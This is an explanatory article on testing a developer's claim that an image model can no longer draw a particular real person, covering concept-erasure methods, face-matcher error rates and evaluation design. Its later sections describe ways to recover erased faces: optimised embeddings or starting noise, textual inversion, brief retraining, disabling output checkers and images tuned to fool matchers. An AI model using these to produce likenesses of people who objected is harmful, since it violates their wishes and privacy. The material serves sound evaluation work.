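# How to verify that an image model cannot depict a particular real person

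## How an image model comes to depict a real person, and how it is stopped

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Many of these models can draw real people because their developers trained them on web photographs whose captions often named the people shown. Suppose one of these people, P, objects, and the developer later replies that its model can no longer draw P.

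The reply does not specify what the developer did. The developer may have retrained the model without P's photographs, altered the trained model, put a filter for P's name in front of it, or added a check that discards any finished picture that is a likeness of P. A likeness is a picture from which people or face-matching software can recognise P. Each of these measures stops some requests and lets others through, so anyone testing the claim needs a rough idea of how the model produces a face.

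### From noise to a picture

Most published research on the question concerns diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that researchers use for most of their tests.

Training works by spoiling pictures. The developer's software compresses a photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and mixes in some random noise. A neural network receives the noisy latent together with the caption and estimates the noise that went in. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink the average error:

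$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

Here ε is the noise that the software added, z_t is the latent at noise level t, c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the estimate of ε made by a network with weights θ.

To make a new picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. After a few dozen rounds, a decoder expands the latent into a full image. A random-number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture, so a single failed attempt to draw P is weak evidence that the model cannot do it.

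A text encoder, which is a separate network, turns each word or word fragment of the prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The embeddings affect the picture through cross-attention layers, each of which has two matrices, W_k and W_v, that convert every embedding into a "key" and a "value". The layer also computes a "query" for each region of the half-finished picture, compares it with all the keys, and adds to that region mostly the values whose keys match best. With the prompt "P on a beach", the region where a face is forming draws on the value for P's name, and the region below it draws on the value for "beach". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes cross-attention as the mechanism that gives words their visual meaning, which is why its method intervenes there.

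Most programs also exaggerate the prompt's effect. At every step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program overshoots in the direction of the difference:

$$\epsilon_{\text{used}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}), \quad \alpha > 1$$

This is called classifier-free guidance, and one of the erasure methods below runs it in reverse.

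Such a model can learn P's face from its training pictures without anyone entering it separately. Rombach and colleagues trained their text-to-image model on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. If enough pictures in such a collection show P and have P's name in their captions, the network's estimates for those pictures improve when the name shifts the estimates towards P's features, so training strengthens the link between the name and the features.

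A person's name takes effect rather late in image generation. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. With either name, the early steps produce a vague outline that could be anybody, and the identity becomes clear only after a turning point. The researchers also point out that the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, so neighbouring words carry traces of the name. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

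### Three routes to the likeness

The obvious way to obtain a picture of P is to type P's name, and nearly all published tests of erasure do this.

A prompt can also describe P without the name, by an office, a film role, a nickname or a famous event. Captions on the web contain such phrases too, so the model learns to link them to P's face separately from the name. *CRCE* (2025), a paper about expressions that refer to the same thing, criticises an early erasure method for acting only on the named concept and ignoring related ones. Lu and colleagues, who built the standard test for celebrities, tested synonyms mainly on objects such as aeroplanes because, they argue, synonyms for objects are precise and generally agreed, while those for celebrities are less so. That is a fair reason for a benchmark, but it means the test gives little evidence about whether such descriptions can still produce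 P's face.

Finally, the user can supply photos of the person. Many services accept an image alongside the prompt, and a user who has the model's weights can briefly train it on three to five photos so that a new word in the prompt produces that person's face. Both methods work even for people who never appeared in the training data. A service can therefore produce pictures of P from an uploaded photo even if the developer is right that the model contains nothing about P.

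### Four places to intervene

Leaving P out of the training data changes what the model learns, but it requires training the model again. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the retraining took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 test prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 pictures from version 2.0, roughly half the 796 from version 1.4. A person's photographs are hard to filter out because searching captions for the name misses every picture whose caption gives only a title or a nickname.

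Concept erasure changes the weights of a trained model, not its training data, so that the model stops producing one chosen thing, here P's face. The edit takes between seconds and hours, and if the developer publishes the weights, they include it. The edit may remove the information about P or only block the usual way of reaching it, and most of the tests in later sections are meant to determine which.

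A request filter blocks certain prompts without changing the model's training data or weights. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden names. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *TEA* that rephrased requests easily get past keyword lists. A list of names also fails when the user uploads a photo with the prompt "this man at a desk", because the prompt contains no name.

A check on the finished image would compare it with reference photos of P using a face matcher, software that scores how likely two face images are to show the same person. It is the only one of the four that can cover all three routes, because it works regardless of how the face got there. But it works only where the developer runs the model. The first Stable Diffusion came with a checker that replaced explicit pictures with a black image, but users could switch it off because the code and weights were public. Methods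 that steer each generation away from an unwanted concept have the same weakness, because they leave the weights unchanged and a user with a copy can leave the steering out.

### Erasing a person from the weights

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) divides erasure methods into those that continue training the model and closed-form methods, which calculate the new weights directly. The usual reference points are ESD ("Erased Stable Diffusion") for the first group and UCE ("Unified Concept Editing") for the second.

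ESD starts from a probability. Let p\*(x) be the probability that the original model generates picture x, and p\*(c|x) the probability that x fits the label c, here P's name. The edited model should then satisfy

$$p_\theta(x) \propto \frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

so that a picture becomes rarer the more strongly the original model associates it with the name. The constant η sets the severity. A diffusion model does not list such probabilities anywhere, but its noise estimates correspond to the direction in which they rise. Gandikota and colleagues use this to turn the wish into a training objective:

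$$L_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - (\epsilon^*(x_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon^*(x_t,t)]) \rVert^2$$

The starred estimates come from a frozen copy of the original network, and x_t is a partly denoised picture. The expression in round brackets is the guidance formula with its sign reversed.

The software keeps two copies of the network, one editable and one frozen. The editable copy produces half-finished pictures from P's name. The frozen copy estimates the noise in each picture with and without the name, and the software combines the two estimates into a target. A training step then moves the editable copy's estimate towards that target. In an invented example, the frozen copy estimates the noise at one point of the picture as 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so the name, which raised the estimate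 by 0.3 before training, lowers it by 0.3 afterwards. The procedure takes 1,000 such steps and needs no photograph of P, because the frozen copy supplies all the information about the face that training needs.

P enters this objective only through c, the embedding of the name, so the objective does not measure whether the face has gone from the network. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. It acts when the name is in the prompt and leaves most of the parts of the network that draw faces unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers, which shape the picture whatever the prompt is. When Gandikota and colleagues applied it to Van Gogh, it also removed features of his style from other painters' styles. Using it to erase a person alters parts of the network that every other face needs. The ESD paper claimed that even a user with the weights could not get round the edit, but later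 attacks did.

UCE does without training. It changes only W_k and W_v, and it looks for the matrix W that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{old}\, c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in K} \lVert W c_j - W_{old}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

E is the set of embeddings to erase, K is the set to keep, and c_i\* is the stand-in for each erased embedding. If the stand-in for P is "a person", the left-hand sum measures how far the new matrix's output for P's name is from the old matrix's output for "a person". The right-hand sum measures how much the outputs for everyone on the keep list change. Both are sums of squares in W, so a single matrix calculation finds the best compromise in less than a minute. The model then processes P's name as if it were "a person" and draws somebody else, but the layers that turned the old signal into P's face are unchanged.

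The compromise gets worse as the list grows. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase artists' names, a score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only slightly, from 31.32 for the unedited model to 30.08 with 100 artists erased, but it fell to 21.06 with 500 erased.

MACE scaled erasure to 100 celebrities in three steps. It first changes how the model processes the words around each name, so that they have the same effect as if the name were absent. It then trains a small add-on for each person that weakens the image's attention to the name, and finally merges all the add-ons with a closed-form calculation. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, where identity forms, so that erasing Bill Clinton does not degrade images of Bill Murray.

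The test that came with it has become the usual one for real people. An automatic celebrity detector tries to name the person in pictures of 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, reran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their own closed-form method added, and got these results after erasing all 100:

| Model | Detector names the erased people | Detector names the retained people | Time for the edit |
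|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.18% | 89.66% | – |
| UCE | 0.00% | 20.92% | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 4.80% | 80.20% | 1,736 s |
| SPEED | 5.87% | 85.54% | 5.0 s |

UCE's perfect score in the left-hand column means little because it also made most of the retained celebrities unrecognisable. A low score can also mean that the picture contains no face. Lu and colleagues observed this with ESD, whose pictures for erased celebrities often did not resemble people at all. Farashah and colleagues found that missing faces explain part of the apparent success of several methods.

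The 4.80% average for MACE also doesn't show whether the erasure worked for P in particular. It represents 24 pictures out of 500, at five pictures per person. Those could be one picture each of 24 people, or nearly every picture of five people on whom the erasure failed, and P might be one of the five. The prompts were also plain requests by name, with no attempt to get around the edit.

Robust methods build attempts to recover the concept into the erasure process. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) alternates between erasing a concept and searching for embeddings that bring it back. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept again using the collected embeddings, with a harmless anchor concept to protect other pictures. The method was tested on nudity, objects and artistic styles, and the paper reports that ordinary pictures largely kept their quality.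 Two later papers, both promoting rival methods, also found STEREO robust but were less favorable about its effect on other pictures. *SuMa* (2025), which includes celebrities among its tasks, found that STEREO resisted an attack that defeated other methods, but with reduced image quality. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), whose examples include erasing Barack Obama while keeping Will Smith, found it more robust than most methods but markedly more damaging to concepts that should have been kept.

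The method of Farashah and colleagues trains only the text encoder, until its output for a prompt about the erased person resembles its output for a harmless prompt. With up to ten celebrities erased, the detector identified them less than 1% of the time. The network that draws the faces is unchanged, so the model still has the means to draw the person, even though prompts about them rarely produce the likeness.

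### Which models the tests cover

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from August 2022. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tabulated 23 erasure methods by the models for which their makers had published tests or code. Twenty covered the first generation of Stable Diffusion, two covered Stable Diffusion 3, and six covered FLUX, a newer model from Black Forest Labs. Even *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), which aimed to test its method across several models, used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

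This is sensible because new methods need to be compared with old ones under the same conditions. But newer models differ in the parts that these methods edit. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process words and picture together in shared attention layers, so the separate cross-attention matrices that UCE rewrites do not exist there in the same form. They also estimate a velocity, the direction from noise towards the picture, whereas older models estimate the noise itself. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's objective for velocities.

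Most tests on newer models have involved things other than people. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) removed styles and objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Infinity, which builds a picture from coarse to fine without denoising. Farashah and colleagues tested nudity and artistic styles on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but celebrities only on version 1.4. The SPEED paper's demonstration on Stable Diffusion 3 contains no real people either. A developer who cites these success rates for a current model is relying on results from a different, much older model and would have to repeat the test for P on the current one.

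## When an image counts as depicting a particular person

Anyone repeating the test for P needs a rule for deciding which pictures show P. Suppose the developer generates 1,000 pictures from prompts with P's name, and its software recognises P in none of them. P's sister looks through the same pictures and recognises P in 40. The counts differ because the software and the sister applied different rules, not because either miscounted.

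The developer might count a picture as depicting P when a face matcher scores it above a threshold, or when a celebrity classifier picks P's name from a fixed list. P would probably prefer to ask people whether it shows P. A broader rule also counts pictures in which the face is vague but the clothes, the setting or the other people identify P. These tests usually agree on a sharp portrait but disagree on doubtful pictures, and an edited model may well produce many of those.

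### How a face matcher works

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the steps. The software finds the face in a picture and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then turns it into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should come out similar for any two pictures of the same person. The software does the same with a reference photo and calculates a similarity score from the two vectors. Many matchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

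$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If P's photo gives (0.6, 0.8) and a generated face gives (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A second face with the vector (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. With a threshold T of 0.5, the matcher accepts the first face as P and rejects the second.

The threshold determines two error rates:

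$$\text{FMR}(T) = \Pr(s \ge T \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(T) = \Pr(s < T \mid \text{same person})$$

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs showing different people that the matcher wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it misses. Raising the match threshold T lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. No setting is correct in itself, and Grother describes the threshold as a policy that the system's owner chooses. A developer who wants to show that the model cannot depict P has a reason to set T high, while P has a reason to set it low, so they should agree on T before generating any images.

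The parties to the verification should agree on a false match rate, because a similarity score means little by itself. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent face matcher gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and another gave it 0.4118. Both scores indicate a strong match, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on the same matcher. A matcher from 2014 gave the photos a score of 2521, which 48% of pairs of different people would reach.

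### Error rates on photographs

NIST tests matchers continuously on government photographs. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by Neurotechnology, which has its own entry in the test, gives the results as of 19 October 2026. NIST's table lists one matcher for each of 451 developers.

| Photos compared | False match rate | Misses, best matcher | Misses, median matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police portraits | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
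| Police portraits 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Almost any matcher on the list works well enough on posed portraits. But image models also produce many turned heads and badly framed faces, and the median matcher misses many more people in those images than the best one does. It is therefore important for a test report to name the matcher used, rather than mention only face recognition.

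The false match rate also depends on who P is. Grother reports results for one matcher whose threshold was set for a nominal 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 1,600 for two men born in Vietnam and about 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana, both about twenty times the nominal rate. A tester therefore has to calibrate the threshold on people of P's sex, age and origin.

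### Error rates on generated faces

NIST's figures come from photographs, and there is much less evidence on how matchers handle generated faces. The most useful is in *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). It collected the names and photos of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, had four image models draw each person four times, and compared the results with the photos using ArcFace, a widely used matcher. For 100 of these people, human raters also judged the resemblance on a five-point scale, with nine ratings per item.

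The matcher's scores and the human ratings correlated at 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.74 for White people, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. It was higher for men (0.65) than for women (0.47). If P is an Asian woman, a low score is therefore rather weak evidence that people would see no resemblance. These correlations don't measure how often the matcher is wrong, so they can't provide a false match rate for generated faces.

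Alper and colleagues average the score over a person's four pictures, which suits their question of how well a model has learned a face. Testers of a claim that a model cannot draw P need to look at the highest scores instead, because a low average can include a good likeness. Scores of 0.70, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.00 average only 0.20, yet the first picture may be an excellent likeness.

The study also found that when a model has no information about a name, it generates a plausible face, apparently based on the sex and ethnicity the name suggests. For example, a model prompted with "Jodie Foster" draws the actress, but when prompted with the made-up name "Jolie Fuster", it draws some other woman. A model with no information about P will likewise generate a plausible face for P's name, and a few of these faces will resemble P by chance.

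Made-up names similar to P's can serve as a rough matched control. The tester generates pictures from P's name and from several of these names, then compares all the pictures with photos of P. If P's name yields 12 matches in 1,000 pictures and the made-up names yield 11, P's name is contributing almost nothing. If the made-up names yield none, the 12 matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

Alper and colleagues also propose a test that needs no photo of P. Pictures of a person the model has learned to depict tend to resemble one another, while invented faces vary more. This consistency and a measure of how distinctive the faces are together explained 58% of the variation in likeness scores for one version of Stable Diffusion XL, but only 33% to 44% for the three other models. The test would be risky as the only check on an erased model, because an edit that makes the model produce one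 stock face for P's name would give consistent pictures that don't depict P.

### The GIPHY detector and its closed list

Most papers on erasing celebrities rely on the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, free software from a company that hosts short looping animations. GIPHY (2019) built it to label the famous faces in its library. Its engineers found just over 2,300 celebrities among the 50,000 most popular searches on the service and trained a neural network on pictures of them. The software finds each face, turns it into a vector and assigns it a name from the list with a confidence score. In GIPHY's test on almost 1,000 popular celebrities, 98% of the names were right when the detector was set to label three-quarters of the material.

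Papers still usually use this detector seven years later. *UnHype* (2026), for example, uses it for the standard celebrity test. Farashah and colleagues count only the detector's first choice of name, whereas *ForceForget* (2026) checks whether the right name is among its top five. The top-five rule is stricter for a claim that a model cannot depict P, because under the first-choice rule a picture that looks slightly more like another actor than like P would pass as "erased".

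A score of zero after erasure also needs to be compared with the score before erasure. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, worked with fast versions of Stable Diffusion that need only a few denoising steps. Before erasure, the detector recognised Angelina Jolie in 61% of the pictures meant to show her from one model and 80% from another. For Brad Pitt, the figures were 58% and 63%. The pictures it didn't recognise may be poor likenesses or failures of the detector, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

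The people in these tests are also easy cases. The standard benchmark uses celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws very recognisably. *Z-Erase* (2026) had to compare pictures by hand to find celebrities whom a newer model, Z-Image Turbo, could draw faithfully, and kept 50 for each group. If P is only moderately well known, a success rate measured on film stars may not apply to P.

If P is a private person, the detector can never return P's name, because the name is not on its list. A model trained on thousands of photos of P would therefore pass with a perfect score. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude images on the forum 4chan, had the same limitation when sorting celebrities from other people. The names that the detector does return in such cases also mean little. In *ReVision* (2026), which alters faces after the picture is finished, the detector sometimes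 suggested other celebrities with a confidence of 0.11 to 0.26, and the paper treats these as ambiguous matches, not as a swap of one celebrity for another. A test for a private person has to use either a matcher with reference photos or human judges.

A newer alternative is to use a model that reads both images and text. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) uses one to rate, from 0 to 4, how closely images resemble reference celebrities. This scale captures partial resemblance, which a yes-or-no label hides, but the ratings need checking against human judgement as much as a matcher's scores do.

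### Pictures with no face in them

Pictures with no detectable face inflate the erasure scores of some methods much more than others. Farashah and colleagues ran a face detector on 250 pictures of erased celebrities for each setting. The detector found a face in only 66% to 74% of the pictures made with ESD, compared with over 98% for UCE and at least 96.8% for their own method.

A picture with no face, such as an empty beach, should not count as depicting P, but it also doesn't show whose face the model would have drawn. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, argue that after Elon Musk is erased from a model, the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" should ideally produce a person who is not Musk. It therefore makes sense to report three counts. If 20 of 1,000 pictures show P, 640 show somebody else and 340 show no face, P appears in 2% of all pictures but in about 3% of those with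 a face.

Software that works on an older model's pictures can also make mistakes on a newer one's. Farashah and colleagues found an example with nudity. A detector of exposed body parts flagged 67.9% of the pictures that the unedited FLUX.1-dev produced from one set of attack prompts. A second system, which judges the whole image against a safety policy, flagged 11.5% of the same pictures. Among the pictures that the first detector still flagged after erasure, the researchers found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. Their experiment did not involve face matchers, but it gives testers good reason to check by eye the results of any automatic judge they carry over to a newer model.

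### What people recognise

Li and colleagues used human voters for a simple check of this kind, though for cartoon characters. They had erased Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob and were using an automatic score for how well a picture fits its prompt. Some rival methods turned Snoopy into something unrecognisable or replaced Mickey with a generic human figure, which can make the erasure look stronger. So Li and colleagues asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to vote on whether each character was visibly gone. Their method succeeded 98.47% of the time by that vote, about the same as a rival method called RECE. Z-Erase, which criticises the field for relying on detectors alone, also used 30 participants, who gave about 50 responses each.

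Most people can recognise Snoopy, but strangers don't know P and can only compare a picture with photos of P, as the raters in *NAMESAKES* did, which is a different task from recognising someone. P's friends and relatives can recognise P even in a poor picture, but once they know what the test is about, they may also see P in pictures that don't depict P.

Evaluators can mix pictures generated from P's name with others generated from made-up names, hide the prompts, and ask people who know P which ones show P. If they pick out 30% of the pictures from P's name and 4% of the others, they are recognising a real likeness. If the figures are 6% and 4%, they are probably guessing.

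People can sometimes recognise a person from context alone. A prompt for P at a rally, for example, might produce a blurred figure at a lectern, wearing P's usual hat, under P's campaign colours. A matcher would have almost no facial detail to compare, but people may know at once who is meant. That makes the picture a likeness, but it is not evidence that the model can draw P's face. The tester can show raters the face alone and then the whole picture to find out whether they recognise P from the face or the context. The tester should also check the prompt, because a model that had never seen P could still draw the hat and colours if the user asked for them.

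### Hard cases

An image that resembles a real person by chance can fool both face-matching software and people, and no match threshold prevents this. Testers can measure whether prompts with the person's name produce the resemblance more often than prompts with made-up names. Whether the law treats a chance lookalike as a picture "of" that person is a separate dispute.

Face matchers can mistake one identical twin for the other. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested matchers on 698 pairs of twins for NIST, with thresholds set to give 1 false match in 10,000 in the general population. Five of the most accurate matchers accepted more than 99% of comparisons between identical twins as the same person, and 78% to 85% of those between same-sex fraternal twins. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because it would have rejected too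 many genuine matches. Matchers have improved a great deal since then, but Grother (2026) still lists twins as an exception, and also lists siblings as a cause of high scores between different people. If P has a famous brother, a match may well be the brother, so somebody who knows both men has to look at the image.

A good caricature is recognisable because it exaggerates a person's features, but the exaggeration also makes the face less like the photographs used to train face-matching software. The software may give the caricature a low score or find no face at all. A developer who relies on it could therefore truthfully report no matches for a model that draws cartoons of the person that anyone would recognise. Only human judges can reliably decide whether a caricature depicts a particular person.

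**An aged face.** The best matchers handle real ageing well, as the police portraits in NIST's table show, although Grother lists very long gaps between photos among the remaining sources of error. If P is 35, a generated picture of P at 80 is harder to match because there is no real photo of P at that age. If P is older, reference photos from several decades help. *NAMESAKES* uses one photo per person and does not account for people whose appearance has changed dramatically.

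**An image optimised for the matcher.** A program can adjust a picture step by step to raise its score until the matcher accepts it, even though people see no resemblance. Grother describes raising the score as the goal of an impersonation attack. He also shows that odd input can easily mislead a matcher, giving the example of a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size that scored highly against a different person. If a test searches automatically for ways to bring P back and uses a matcher's score as its target, that matcher can't also judge the results. A matcher the developer used is unsuitable too, because the developer might have trained the erasure until that matcher stopped recognising P, even though people still could.

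### Confirming a match

Suppose the tester sets the matcher to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and generates 10,000 pictures. Even a model that cannot draw P would then produce one false match on average (10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1). If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

The actual number of false alarms could be much higher. Comparing each picture with five photos of P and keeping the best score can produce up to five times as many. If P belongs to a group whose members the matcher confuses at twenty times its nominal rate, the expected count rises from 1 to 20. False alarms also tend to cluster, because a model that happens to generate a face like P's may do so repeatedly.

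A second matcher helps, but less than it would if the two matchers' errors were independent. In that case, if each accepted a wrong face once in 10,000 comparisons, both would accept the same wrong face once in 100 million. In practice, they make many of the same mistakes, as all five did with the twins. People should look at whatever both matchers accept.

Requiring agreement also means missing more true likenesses. Fuchi and Takagi count an erased concept as still present only if two separate models detect it. If each of two judges independently misses 10% of true likenesses, requiring both to agree misses 19%. This matters because a single overlooked likeness would be enough to refute the claim that the model can never draw P. The tester does better to start with a loose threshold and have people check the matches strictly. At 1 false match in 1,000, a run of 10,000 pictures produces about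 ten false alarms, which a few people can look through in minutes.

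## What "cannot" means: the weights, the service and the uploaded photo

A developer who tells P that its model can no longer draw P may mean either that the weights hold no information specific to P or that nobody can get a picture of P out of the system. Either claim can be true while the other is false, as four cases show.

A user can upload a holiday photo of P to a service whose model was trained without any pictures of P, ask for the same person at an office desk, and get a good likeness. P's face came from the photo, and the weights supplied only a general ability to draw faces. Concept erasure can't prevent this, because the weights hold nothing about P to erase. This is the most important case because image services now advertise the ability to transform uploaded photos. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described a model that takes in images and transforms them. According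 to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), users can now change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details.

In another case, P has an identical twin who acts in films. The developer deletes every photo of P and retrains the model. Prompting it with the twin's name still produces a face that P's colleagues would mistake for P's.

Suppose the developer trained its model on thousands of captioned photos of P, but runs it only on its own servers, where a face matcher compares every finished picture with photos of P. As long as the matcher catches every likeness, no user receives one. But the weights still encode P's face in detail, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the matcher.

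A developer might erase P with UCE, which leaves the layers that draw P's face unchanged, and offer users only a text box. If no other wording produces P's face, users can't generate a picture of P, although the weights still encode the face.

In the cases of the uploaded photo and the twin, the claim about the weights is true but the claim about the output is false. The reverse is true for the matcher and the text box.

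### Suppression and removal

Suppression blocks the usual way of producing P's likeness, but the weights still hold the information needed to draw it. After removal, the weights hold no more information about P than if the model had never trained on P's pictures. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that achieving one does not achieve the other. Most methods for generative models only suppress. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the same problem in language models, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice because true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters.

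Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write the usual aim of erasure as a condition on prompts. Adapted to P, it reads

$$p_\theta(x \in X_P \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Here X_P is the set of likenesses of P, and C is the list of prompts the developer dealt with. A model can meet this condition and still draw P from a prompt outside C or from an input other than a prompt.

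Removal requires a comparison with another model. Let D be the training data, D_P the part of it that shows P, and A the training procedure. The ideal is a model that the developer trains from the beginning on everything except D_P. An edited model with weights θ′ matches that ideal if

$$\Pr[T(\theta') = 1] \approx \Pr[T(A(D \setminus D_P)) = 1] \quad \text{for every test } T$$

where T = 1 means that the test produced P's face. The probability on the right is not zero. A model retrained without P will still draw a face like P's now and then by chance, and may draw P whenever a user uploads a good photo. So removal doesn't mean that P never appears. It means that P appears about as readily as if the developer had never used P's pictures.

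Researchers often call the retrained model the "gold standard", but few can afford it. Training has random elements, and Bogen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data can produce quite different pictures from the same prompt. A fair comparison would therefore need several retrained models. If each took as much processor time as retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0, five would take 750,000 hours to settle one person's complaint. An outside tester would also need the developer's training data. Some procedures reduce the retraining, but the developer has to build them into the original training, so they come too late for most existing models.

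The developer would also have to decide which pictures belong in D_P. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the set should include family photos, or photos with the person in the background. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but did include people's own snapshots of him, and the model still draws a recognisable Mickey. Similarly, a developer who deletes only the portraits captioned with P's name could end up with a model that still draws a recognisable P.

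### Access, effort and materials

Anyone who says that a model cannot draw P should add who tried, how hard and with what. For example, they might say that two testers tried 10,000 prompts in the public text box, without photos of P, and got no likeness. This claim is much narrower than "cannot", but another tester can check it.

A test can give opposite results depending only on whether the tester has access to the model's weights. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to generate Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert with versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to erase them, using 50 target pictures for each person. After erasure with ESD, three methods that searched for prompts without the weights succeeded at most 12% of the time, while two that used the weights succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. After erasure with STEREO, a more robust method, all five failed on every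 attempt, so a tester who relied on prompts would have passed these models for all three people. But when the researchers used no text and calculated a starting noise from each target picture, a detector recognised Swift in 94% of the results, Musk in 46% and Lambert in 64%.

| Access level | What the tester can do | What it refutes if P's face appears |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, text only | Type prompts and vary the seed | Both claims, unless the prompt described the face, the service looked up a photo, or the match was chance |
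| Public interface with photo upload | Add a photo of P | The claim about the output only |
| Text embeddings | Feed in embeddings that belong to no real word | The claim about the output, for anyone with this access; the claim about the weights only with a matched control, if photos of P guided the search |
| Starting noise | Choose the noise from which the picture develops | The same as for text embeddings |
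| Weights | All of the above, plus switching off filters, training further and inspecting the network | The claim about the weights, with the same condition on photos; not the claim that a hosted service never delivers P |

The last row matters when interpreting tests of both the weights and the service. A tester who gets P's face out of the weights alone hasn't shown that users of the hosted service can do so, because the service's filters may still block the picture. But once the developer publishes the weights, everyone has full access to them, and results from the public interface are little evidence of what people can do.

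Retraining an erased model until the concept returns can take less effort than expected. Liu and Zhang did it for one erased object in about four to six minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

What the tester gives the model gets the least attention in published results. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests erased models with prompts, learned embeddings, partly masked pictures of the erased concept and half-finished pictures from the unedited model. A half-finished picture can give the model far more information than a three-word prompt, because it may already contain the outline of what the tester is looking for.

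### The reference-photo problem

When a test brings back P's face, the usual argument runs as follows:

1. The test produced P's face from the edited model.
2. The test did not supply the face.
3. Therefore the weights held it.

The first premise depends on the rules for recognising a likeness and ruling out chance. The conclusion follows if both premises hold, and they usually do when the prompt is a plain name, because the letters of P's name contain no information about the shape of P's nose. If the name produces images of P far more often than made-up names do, the model must have learned to connect the name with the face. The case is less clear when the prompt is a long description of P's features, because the tester has put part of the face into words.

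The second premise fails whenever a test uses photos of P, as many of the strongest tests do. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) brought back the erased faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie with textual inversion, which learns an artificial word from a few pictures. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes textual inversion as a way for users to inject concepts from reference images. If the tester injected the face, its appearance in the output is weak evidence that the weights already contained it.

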